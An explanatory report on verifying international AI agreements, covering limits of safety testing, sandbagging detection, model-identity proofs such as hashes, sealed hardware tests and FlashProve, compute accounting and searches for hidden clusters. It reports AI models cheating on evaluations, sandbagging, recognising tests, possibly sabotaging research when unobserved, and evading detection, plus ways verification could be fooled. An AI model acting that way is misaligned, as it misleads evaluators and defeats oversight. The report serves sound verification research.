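The limit of about 3/*n* on the success rate of break-ins also applies to the rate of misbehaviour. To derive it, let *f* be the probability that a model misbehaves in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that it behaves properly in all *n* is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 95 per cent confidence, a clean record rules out any value of *f* for which this probability is less than 5 per cent.

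To find the limit, set (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so *f* is about 3/*n*, or 1 per cent for 300 trials. Excluding a rate above one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and have passed only 300 clean trials, they could still fail nearly 10,000 times a day.

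Trials also have to be independent. Evaluators who run ten scenarios 30 times each have 300 results, but if the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, they effectively have only ten observations. The limit is then 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 26 per cent.

Even a large number of independent trials can bound a model's failure rate only in the kinds of situation that the evaluators sampled. For example, a model might have a chance to alter its own monitoring in 2 per cent of its real tasks and misbehave in half of those. If no test includes such a chance, the model could pass a million tests and still fail in at least 1 per cent of its real tasks. A hidden trigger is the extreme case, because the model may behave perfectly in every test that lacks the trigger.

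Souly and colleagues gave four models simulated work as research assistants, with opportunities to sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case of sabotage. But they acknowledged that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. The models could barely distinguish the simulated ordinary coding work from real sessions, but they could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests. A failure rate calculated from those transcripts would apply to the simulation, but perhaps not to a real laboratory.

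### How far deeper access helps

METR found the visible cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. A later model that seemed much better behaved could be more worrying, since training might have taught it to evade detection. METR thinks evaluators can't check for this in a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

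Fine-tuning worked best in the sandbagging game. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been. This matters little for a capability threshold, because inspectors need to know what a model can do, not why it failed earlier. But training on one kind of task did not reliably bring out abilities hidden in another, and evaluators may have no correct answer to train on when a task is dangerous or new. Taylor and colleagues also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for other reasons.

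A model's activations can reveal information missing from its answers. In the game, simple classifiers trained on activations correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the double negatives caused false alarms. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. An evaluator could use this method to estimate how much a test result depends on the model recognising the test, but only for signals researchers have already found.

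**Training records** might have decided the game, because the data that the red team used would have contained the password and the deliberately poor answers. Evaluators can also use checkpoints to see when a habit developed. Li and colleagues report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced test awareness rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training, so evaluators could compare its behaviour before and after the rise. However, a dishonest developer could leave the incriminating training stage out of the records.

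**Logs of real use** help make tests more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take anonymised conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 judged that it was being tested 99.72 per cent of the time under OpenAI's older method and 5.12 per cent of the time in the simulation, close to the 5.38 per cent in real use.

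The forecasts are useful but rough. OpenAI's median error was a factor of 1.5, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would therefore be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly tenfold. METR's team at Anthropic can't see customer data, but Williams and colleagues found that public chat collections also produce informative forecasts. Old conversations are probably a poor guide to situations that arise only because a new model is more capable, and many of those situations would matter for an agreement.

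### Records of what a developer did

Negotiators could avoid many of these problems by limiting what developers do instead of what their models can do. Scher and Thiergart (2024) give this view some support in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warning that inspectors may be unable to verify many important properties of AI systems even if they can test securely and be sure they have the right model. By contrast, whether a developer started a training run on a certain day is a yes-or-no question.

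A limit on training compute fits this approach well, because a model that recognises a test can't change how many operations were used to train it. But Scher and Thiergart expect verification to be difficult here too. Runs can be spread over several sites, and inspectors who wanted to check a declared run by repeating part of it would need a data centre that both sides trusted. Better algorithms also let developers train more capable models with the same compute, so inspectors could confirm that every developer had kept to the limit while the models became steadily more dangerous.

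A ban on releasing any model that can guide a novice through building a biological weapon is hard to verify, because no record proves that a model lacks an ability. The parties could instead require the developer to follow a procedure. The developer would give evaluators an unfiltered version of the model for 20 business days, let them fine-tune it on an agreed number of examples, and withhold the model if it succeeded at the test tasks more than a set number of times. Inspectors could check each step against dates, logs and results.

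Under this version, a developer could follow every step and still release a dangerous model that the tests had missed. Compliance is easier to verify because the developer has promised less. This may still be the better clause, since the parties could settle most disputes from the records. They could also agree that a confirmed success after release would suspend the model, even without proof that the developer had cheated.

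## Proving which model was tested without revealing it

A rule that evaluators must test a model for 20 business days is worthless if the developer gives them the wrong model. The developer might hand over an earlier checkpoint, or let them test one model and then serve another. Customers would probably not notice. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes a provider can make while keeping a model's name the same: substituting a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely, altering the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, or cutting the amount of reasoning. A company would make these changes to save money, but a state evading an agreement might instead run a stronger model under the name of the one it had declared.

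Evaluators could take away a copy of the weights and compare it with what the developer runs, but anyone with a copy can use the model, so no developer would give one to a rival state. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who sees them can train its next model to pass. Scher and Thiergart name three difficulties with testing another country's models: making sure the model is the right one, keeping the process secure for both parties, and making the tests effective. Cryptography and secure hardware can help identify the model and protect both sides' secrets, but they can't make the tests more effective.

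### Committing to a model with a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to reconstruct a model's weights from their hash. A developer can therefore give the other parties the hash of its weights before an evaluation without revealing the weights. If the developer later swaps in another model, anyone able to hash the new file will see that the hashes don't match.

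Evaluators can commit to their questions in the same way. They should add a long random number before hashing, because otherwise the developer could guess a question and check it against the hash. If the developer later claims that the evaluators changed the test after seeing the model, the evaluators can give the questions and the random number to an arbiter, who hashes them again and compares the result with the original hash.

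The developer also has to hash everything else that affects the model's behaviour, such as the hidden instructions, the number format and the filters, because the same weights can behave quite differently with different instructions.

A hash identifies a model but reveals nothing about what it does. Changing one weight in a trillion alters the hash as completely as replacing the whole model, so inspectors can't tell from the hash whether a change is trivial or serious. The developer could also hash a harmless model and run a dangerous one. Inspectors need to confirm that the hash matches both the model they test and the model in use.

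### A test that neither side can watch

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed part of a chip that encrypts the data it works on, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. The chip can also issue a hardware attestation, a signed message that identifies the code and data it is running. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol in which auditors and model providers load the model, the audit code and the test data into TEEs, run the tests, and publish signed results in a public registry. Under an agreement between states, such a test might work like this:

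1. Both sides read the test program and approve it. Its inputs are the weights and the questions, and its only output is a score.
2. The chip loads the program, hashes it, and signs the hash with a private key stored inside the chip.
3. Each side checks the signature and the hash. The developer then sends the sealed environment a key to its encrypted weights, and the evaluators send a key to their encrypted questions.
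4. The program hashes the weights and stops if the result differs from the hash that the developer registered. If they match, it puts the questions to the model and marks the answers.
5. The chip signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the program, weights and questions. The program then erases everything else.

Lost speed is not much of an obstacle to using a TEE. Song cites measurements on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, in which a TEE reduced tokens processed per second by 2.9 per cent when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4 per cent when it handled one.

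The test program is a more likely point of failure. A bug could leak secrets along with the score, and even a correct program reveals more as its output becomes more detailed. Evaluators would learn more from a score for each question than from a total, but those scores would also help a developer work out what the questions were about.

Secrecy also prevents evaluators from seeing what the model did. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating because it could examine the model's submissions. A program that produced only a total would have counted the stolen answers as correct unless its designers had anticipated the cheating. Elicitation is also harder, because evaluators improve their prompts and tools by studying failed attempts. Sealed tests therefore work best for fixed questions with checkable answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might one day run more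 complex evaluations and report only the conclusion, but this would depend on favourable advances in the technology.

### Keeping track of later versions

If a developer updates its model every week and the evaluation takes 20 business days, the public will be using a model about four versions newer than the tested one when the evaluation ends. Each update also changes the hash. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that auditors need to know whether the running model is still the one that outsiders evaluated.

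With a signed version record, inspectors could trace any declared version back to the last one that evaluators tested. With every update, the developer would add an entry containing the new version's hash, the hash of the version it came from, the date and a description of the change, such as further training on 5,000 examples. Each entry would also include the hash of the entry before it. If the developer later rewrote an old entry, the hashes in all the entries after it would no longer match, and anyone who had kept a copy would notice.

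But the developer writes the record and could describe a large change as a small one. Inspectors could check an entry by repeating the update from the earlier checkpoint, which should take far less compute than repeating the original training run. They would still need a secure place to do this. They also can't use the record to find a version that the developer never entered.

The parties would have to decide which updates require new tests. Full evaluations every week would be impossible, but a sealed test could run automatically on each new version once both sides had approved the program. The parties could reserve the full 20-day evaluation for updates that used more than an agreed amount of computing power, or for any version whose score in the sealed test rose sharply.

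### Recomputing answers from real use

To check whether users' answers come from the declared model, inspectors can recompute a sample of them. The developer records every request with its hidden instructions, the reply, and the random numbers that influenced the choice of words. At the end of the day, it publishes a single hash of all the records so that it can't alter them afterwards undetected. The inspectors pick a random sample only after the hash is published. They then run the declared model on the same inputs and compare the results.

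The comparison has to allow for small numerical differences between chips. Song cites a method called DiFR that can distinguish a model from a copy whose weights have been compressed to 4 bits. DiFR scored above 0.999 on this task, where 1 is perfect.

Song objects that such methods require the checker to have the weights, the full text of the conversation and the random numbers, none of which a customer of a closed model has. Embedded evaluators, however, could run the comparison on the developer's own systems. METR's team at Anthropic can't see customer data, but software could compare the replies and show the team only how many failed to match.

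Checking is much cheaper when the weights are public. Running a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of weights by lists of numbers. To check the claim that a table *M* multiplied by a list *x* gives *y*, a checker can choose a random list *r* and test whether

(*r* × *M*) × *x* = *r* × *y*

If *y* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided the checker draws *r* from a large enough range. Computing *r* × *M* takes as long as the original multiplication, so *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the table in advance and uses a list *r* of mostly zeros. With this system, a laptop without a separate graphics card received and checked 7 to 15 tokens a second from Llama 4, a 400-billion-weight model that the laptop could not have run itself. The method would suit open models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, but not the versions that their developers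 keep private.

### Proving an answer without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that applies the idea to language models, on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

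The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which serves as a fingerprint, much like a hash. For each request, it then produces a proof that the committed model gave the reply. A checker can check this proof using only the commitment, the request and the reply.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. On one H100, the system proved about 110 tokens a second. Help Net Security gives the other costs:

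| Item | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Computing time compared with ordinary processing of the same text | About 72 times across runs, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

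FlashProve is much faster than VerInf, an earlier system. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would prove 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf needed 14.3 hours to do this with the same model. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described zero-knowledge checks as thousands of times slower than ordinary use of a model.

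But the proof applies to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always chooses words predictably. Commercial systems mostly use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently, and often choose words partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version, and none matched its top-ranked token at every position. An honest developer would therefore fail a strict check. FlashProve can also allow some mismatches, but a reply that passes this looser check might have come from somewhere else.

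FlashProve currently handles at most 1,024 tokens and works only with models that, like Maverick, use only part of their network for each token. An AI agent that works for hours would exceed that limit many times over. Infobae adds that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights, and that the system does not hide a model's architecture. Anthropic normally withholds the architecture even from METR's embedded team, so it would have to change either that policy or the prototype before using FlashProve on its own models under a treaty.

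A valid proof also doesn't establish how much computation the chips did. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a model has many weights, but they are zero or so regular that the computer can skip much of the calculation. A developer might use such a model to claim that its chips were answering customers when some of them were training a secret model.

Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, is an attempt to prove replies from unmodified commercial software while also hiding the model's architecture. It checks a random selection of the calculations behind each reply. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the calculations or tokens without failing the check, although a reply that came entirely from another model should still fail. Stricter settings require more computation. With Qwen3-0.6B, a model of only 600 million weights, proving a reply took about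 570 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds to generate it. Song therefore proposes proving at most 1 per cent of replies, selected after the provider has committed to all of them. Since proving a reply takes roughly 103 times as much computation as generating it, proving 1 per cent would about double the provider's total computation.

### One per cent from another model

A developer that answers a million requests a day could declare Model A but secretly send 1 per cent of those requests, 10,000 a day, to an undeclared Model B.

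The developer registers the hash of Model A. The model then answers 500 secret questions in a sealed test, and the chip signs a statement linking the passing score to that hash. Two weeks later the developer updates the model, enters the new version in the signed record, and passes the automatic test again. So far the developer has followed every rule, and the records contain no sign of Model B.

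Inspectors next ask for the hash of one day's request records and draw 300 records at random. On average, three of them contain replies from Model B. The chance of drawing at least one such record is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent. Song reports that tests based only on a model's visible answers fail when a provider substitutes 20 per cent of them or less, so customers who compared answers would have been unlikely to notice.

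Recomputation is the better choice for now. Recomputing 300 replies should take about as much computation as producing them did. With FlashProve, if Model A were the size of Maverick and every request used 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove all 300 in about 47 minutes after the initial preparation. The proofs would fill 5.6 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take 85 minutes. That is practical, but if the developer had used ordinary arithmetic, the strict check could reject most of the honest replies along with those from Model B.

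Even recomputation can produce false alarms. If differences between chips cause 1 per cent of honest replies to fail, inspectors should expect three failures in 300 from a developer that is not cheating. If the rate is one in 10,000, a sample of 300 has about a 3 per cent chance of containing a false alarm. The parties would need to measure this rate before the agreement took effect, and inspectors would need the right to draw a larger sample after a failure. A confirmed mismatch would prove that something other than the declared model had answered, but inspectors would still have to test Model B to find out whether it was dangerous.

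A more careful cheat would leave the 10,000 requests out of the records. Inspectors could then open ordinary accounts, send 300 requests of their own, and check that each appeared in the records with the same reply. They would again have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing Model B if the developer chose at random which requests went to it. But if only the developer's own researchers or one government ministry used Model B, the inspectors' requests would never reach it, and the hashes, sealed test and version record would all look correct. These checks would also miss a model running at an undeclared site.

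### Trust in a rival's chips

A hardware attestation is reliable only while the chip's private key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. With an attestation key, a cheat could also lie about what the chip was running. Song objects that TEEs only transfer trust from the AI provider to the chip's manufacturer. Chinese officials might suspect that an American chip could sign false statements on request, and American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

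Researchers have broken secure hardware before, using an attack called Foreshadow in 2018 to extract attestation keys from Intel processors. Merbaum and colleagues caution that the guarantees of TEEs may not always hold in practice. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the protection promised for the H100 does not extend to sophisticated physical attacks. A customer renting chips in a distant data centre might accept that exclusion, but a host state has the chips in its own building and can attack them with laboratory equipment. If it succeeded, it could forge a passing score or steal the evaluators' questions. If the test took place in the inspectors' country instead, the developer would risk having its weights stolen.

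The parties could run each test on chips from both countries. A cheat would then have to break both kinds of chip to forge a result, but a spy would need to break only one to steal the weights or questions. The parties could also place a separate secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

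Cryptographic proofs avoid much of this problem because a Chinese inspector could check one on a computer made in China. He would still have to trust the checking software. FlashProve includes a slow verifier with formal mathematical guarantees and a fast one without them. The two agreed on every test proof, but Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code match exactly. Ticong points out that the inspector would also need to get the model's fingerprint from someone he trusts, because a proof tied to the wrong fingerprint would still pass.

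FlashProve also can't replace the sealed test, because the provider sees every question. Evaluators could use it to prove that a particular model produced the answers, but they couldn't safely reuse the questions. Merbaum and colleagues' method can hide the questions from the machine that does most of the computation, but only for models with public weights. Of the tools described here, only a TEE protects both the weights and the questions during a test.

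### What has worked at frontier scale

Hashing works on files of any size, and hardware attestation is already on sale. The tests of complete systems are much more limited.

| Work | Largest relevant test | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| *Attestable Audits* | Common benchmarks on Llama-3.1, inside TEEs | A closed frontier model, tested in a building controlled by a hostile state |
| FlashProve | Replies from a 400-billion-weight open model | Long conversations, ordinary arithmetic and a hidden architecture |
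| FlashProve-Next | Complete replies from a model of 600 million weights; a model of 4 billion with fewer checks | Complete replies from a large model, at an affordable cost |
| Maverick | Checked replies from a 400-billion-weight model on a laptop | Any model whose weights are secret |

None of these tests followed a closed frontier model from evaluation through its weekly updates to the answers customers received. The company Attestable reports proving 53 to 77 tokens a second with a smaller model, but Attestable has not published its code, according to Infobae. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that no laboratory, including Anthropic, currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

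Embedded evaluators could start recomputing random samples of replies on the developer's own machines before these systems are ready, if they had a record of requests and permission to run the declared model. A foreign government would still have to trust their report of the result, but developers could use the trials to find out how often replies that did come from the declared model fail to match. Negotiators of any later agreement would need to know that rate.

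## What evaluators inside a company cannot see

Hashes, sealed tests and recomputed replies all require a model that a developer has declared. Evaluators inside the developer can also examine its purchase records, computing logs and messages, but nothing outside the company. A country could pass every inspection at its declared developers and still break an agreement elsewhere. It might run a second cluster (a large group of linked chips) in an unlisted building, give the work to a secret military project, or pay a firm in a country that never signed. It might also skip training and use someone else's weights, stolen or openly published.

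### What might show up inside

A hidden cluster is easiest to notice if it belongs to the company where the evaluators work. Invoices might list 120,000 chips when the declared sites hold only 100,000. The hidden work might also affect the company's declared models. Scher (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026) expects a covert group with small secret data centres to want to use the large monitored ones for its biggest training runs. Someone reviewing the code for those runs might find a new training method with no record of the experiments that led to it. A model that improved more than its declared training could explain would also look suspicious. Scher cautions that such a gap could justify only a closer look, because researchers can't yet reliably predict how much a model should improve.

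A military project might recruit the developer's staff. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development, so evaluators might notice if six of a company's best people left in one month and their colleagues were vague about where they had gone. An unfamiliar codename in a calendar might make evaluators more suspicious. But researchers also leave to found start-ups, and evaluators have no right to enter a ministry to check whether they went there. If the armed forces had recruited elsewhere and bought their own chips, the developer's documents might contain nothing about the project.

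The evaluators would probably learn about a foreign firm only if it did business with the developer, for example by renting its chips.

Someone who steals a model's weights has to move a large file, about a terabyte for 10<sup>12</sup> weights at one byte each, and security logs might record the transfer. But Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state, and such a thief might leave no record. After the theft there is no training run to detect, and running a model takes relatively few chips. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can download them, and the evaluators inside the company can't know who has trained them further or for what purpose.

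Evaluators may therefore find useful leads, but finding none is weak evidence that a country is complying. The evidence is even weaker if their contract is narrow. Apollo's team at OpenAI, for example, would have little reason to examine chip invoices.

### Counting chip-hours

Evaluators can search for missing compute more systematically than for the other traces. With compute accounting, they check whether the declared work leaves enough chip-hours over for a forbidden run. One chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe several methods. The simplest uses this formula:

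chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves.

As an illustration, suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> an hour. If they all run throughout a 90-day quarter, they supply 216 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, each chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and the whole quarter yields about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The developer declares the following work:

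| Declared use (illustrative) | Operations | Chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| One large training run | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 83 million |
| Experiments and smaller runs | 0.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 49 million |
| Answering customers | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 83 million |
| Total | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 215 million |

The declaration looks complete because only about a million chip-hours are unexplained, but an error of four percentage points in utilisation could hide a large training run. If the developer's engineers had secretly reached 44 per cent utilisation rather than 40, the same work would have taken only 196 million chip-hours, leaving 20 million for something else. Meta's 16,384 H100 chips supplied slightly more than that in 54 days of training Llama 3, according to figures in Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a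 Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* At 44 per cent utilisation, the spare chip-hours would yield about 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly three times what Wasil and colleagues estimated for the largest training runs of 2024.

Inspectors could guard against the trick by assuming that every developer reaches 44 per cent. An honest developer that reached only 40 per cent would then seem to be hiding 20 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest inspectors could help such a developer make its code more efficient.

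The real uncertainty may be larger than in this example. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task, hardware and software. Power meters help, but chips often repeat calculations instead of storing the results, which uses energy without adding to the declared total.

Embedded evaluators could narrow the margin by reading the software records that show which job ran on which chips, measuring how long part of a declared run takes when repeated on the same machines, and asking engineers why a job was slow. Anthropic withdrew the part of METR's project that came closest to this.

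Even very accurate accounting would miss much AI research. Scher cites Barnett's finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Eight chips are 0.008 per cent of the 100,000 in the example. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a covert team would eventually need more chips to find out which were worth using.

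### Looking for undeclared clusters

Compute accounting covers only chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how many others there might be. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, though not necessarily to their locations. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

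Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because their cooling equipment is distinctive. One image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning.

Whether a cluster of 10,000 chips matters depends on the limit in the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100-class chips would reach the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in almost eight years.

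A state that actively hid its data centre could probably build a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Teague and colleagues consider whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. Power and cooling would be manageable, but large clusters need constant repairs. A Meta cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and someone often has to unplug and clean parts by hand. The builders would also need specialised ships to lay power cables, and perhaps only 20 to 30 exist. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would more likely choose an underground site or a building disguised as another industry.

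Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for buildings, partly because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might train one model together. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could monitor new production fairly closely, but they would still have to find chips that buyers already had when the agreement began.

### Six layers of verification

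Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no large undeclared cluster exists. A cheat will look for the task that inspectors do worst. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a secret run at a declared site but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret site, a rational cheat would build the secret site, and the real detection rate would be 20 per cent.

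Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle perform all four tasks.

| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work, or refuse forbidden work | Limited versions exist, but probably not secure enough | A rival may control the chip's manufacture or the building it is in |
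| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | Needs research and new devices | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and inspectors rerun samples of declared work | Needs research, sensors and a computing site that both sides trust | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
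| Whistleblower programmes | Staff deliberately report violations | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions or slips expose a false declaration | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

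A loyal workforce can't hide what the three technical layers record simply by keeping quiet. But Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to evade these layers until research makes substantial progress. Repairs could also be expensive, since some flaws in a chip's hardware are permanent and the chip would have to be replaced. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

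Embedded evaluators could help run most of the six layers in this scheme, though they are not a separate layer themselves. They could interview staff, receive whistleblowers' reports, collect sensor readings and test declared models. This would help mainly with the three tasks that concern declared work and declared chips. Scher's list of 28 possible mechanisms includes full-time auditors. Scher expects automated checks, such as AI review of code, to work best at declared organisations, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding covert projects.

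### People who might talk

Whistleblowers need a safe way to reach inspectors and enough information to recognise a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the host couldn't tell who had reported something. Each employee would see what the developer had declared about their own work, on a screen hidden from both sides' representatives. An engineer who doesn't know what the treaty forbids could still notice that the cluster she works on is missing from the declaration. The OpenAI pilot offers no such privacy to employees who aren't on the approved list.

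Inspectors could pay rewards only for allegations they had confirmed independently, which would discourage invented ones. Scher adds that offers of asylum might need to include a whistleblower's family.

The builders, guards, accountants and suppliers who know about a secret site may never visit the developer's offices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also mentions heating and cooling technicians who could reveal an undeclared facility, but it gives interviews only a supplementary role. Embedded evaluators would have little chance of meeting these people unless the agreement also gave inspectors access to suppliers and contractors.

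Large projects are harder to keep secret. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each person on such a project had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99<sup>287</sup>, or about 94 per cent. For a team of 20, it is 18 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and a state could make each person less likely to reveal a violation by choosing loyal people and watching them closely. Automation could also shrink the team. Scher warns that once AI systems can do most AI research, a covert project may need computing power but hardly any human experts. Some people would probably still have to build and maintain the data centre.

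Intelligence agencies can look for a secret project without the host's permission, and embedded evaluators could follow up on what they find. If an agency learned the address of a suspicious building, evaluators could check whether the company had sent chips there. But the agency might withhold its evidence to protect an informant, and other governments might suspect it of inventing the story. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since both have strong reasons to report cheating.

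### How several weak checks combine

Suppose embedded evaluators have a 40 per cent chance of detecting a violation, whistleblowers 30 per cent and intelligence agencies 20 per cent. These figures, like the others in the rest of this section, are illustrative. The cheat escapes only if all three fail. If they fail independently, the combined chance of detection is

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.66

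Three checks that would each probably fail therefore have about a 66 per cent chance of catching the cheat together.

However, the checks may all miss the same violations. A small team of carefully chosen soldiers at a secret site could evade evaluators, whistleblowers and spies alike. Suppose half of all violations are easy to find, and the three checks have a 75, 55 and 35 per cent chance of detecting them. The other half are well hidden, and each check has only a 5 per cent chance. The averages are still 40, 30 and 20 per cent, but the combined chance of detection is now about 93 per cent for the easy violations and 14 per cent for the well-hidden ones, for an average of 53 per cent. A cheat who can choose will choose the well-hidden kind and face only a 14 per cent chance of detection.

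Evading one check can also make another more likely to succeed. A state that builds underwater to avoid satellites has to involve contractors, and Baker and colleagues point out that any of them might reveal the project.

Adding checks also adds false alarms. If each of three independent checks has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest state, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 6 per cent. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest asking for clarification and carrying out a focused investigation before penalising anyone.

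### When the risk of detection deters

Let *G* be what a government gains by cheating if nobody finds out, and *L* what it loses if it is caught, both compared with keeping to the agreement. If the chance of detection is *p*, its expected gain from cheating is

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

Cheating doesn't pay if this is less than zero. Rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

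If the gain and the loss are equal, the chance of detection must exceed 50 per cent to deter a government, so the three independent checks, at 66 per cent, would be enough. But if the government could choose a well-hidden project with a 14 per cent chance of detection, the loss would have to be about six times the gain. If the gain were three times the loss, the chance of detection would have to exceed 75 per cent, so even 66 per cent would be too low. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives about 90 per cent as the target in nuclear safeguards for detecting significant diversions of material.

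The formula assumes that detection leads to punishment. If other states punished only half of the violations they detected, a 66 per cent chance of detection would deter no better than a 33 per cent chance when punishment always follows. The loss is also smaller if the cheating state can keep the model it has trained. A government that expects a secret project to bring a decisive military lead may value *G* so highly that no realistic inspection system could deter it.

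### Is partial coverage worth having?

Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden sites determines whether verification succeeds, because without it inspectors monitor only the computing power that states choose to show them. Partial coverage could do harm if a state that kept to the agreement slowed down because of reassuring reports from its rival's declared companies, while the rival moved ahead in secret. The danger increases as better algorithms let smaller clusters train more capable models.

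Others are more hopeful. Scher and Thiergart note that most of the technical methods they examined need years of research, but think physical access could often substitute for them. Inspectors at the declared companies would also force anyone cheating to work without the largest data centres and many of the most experienced staff. Scher informally guesses that worldwide effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level if an agreement made the research illegal, depending on how credible the enforcement was. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could prevent violations indefinitely, but think inspections of the most advanced systems could give states time to prepare defences before those systems' abilities spread.

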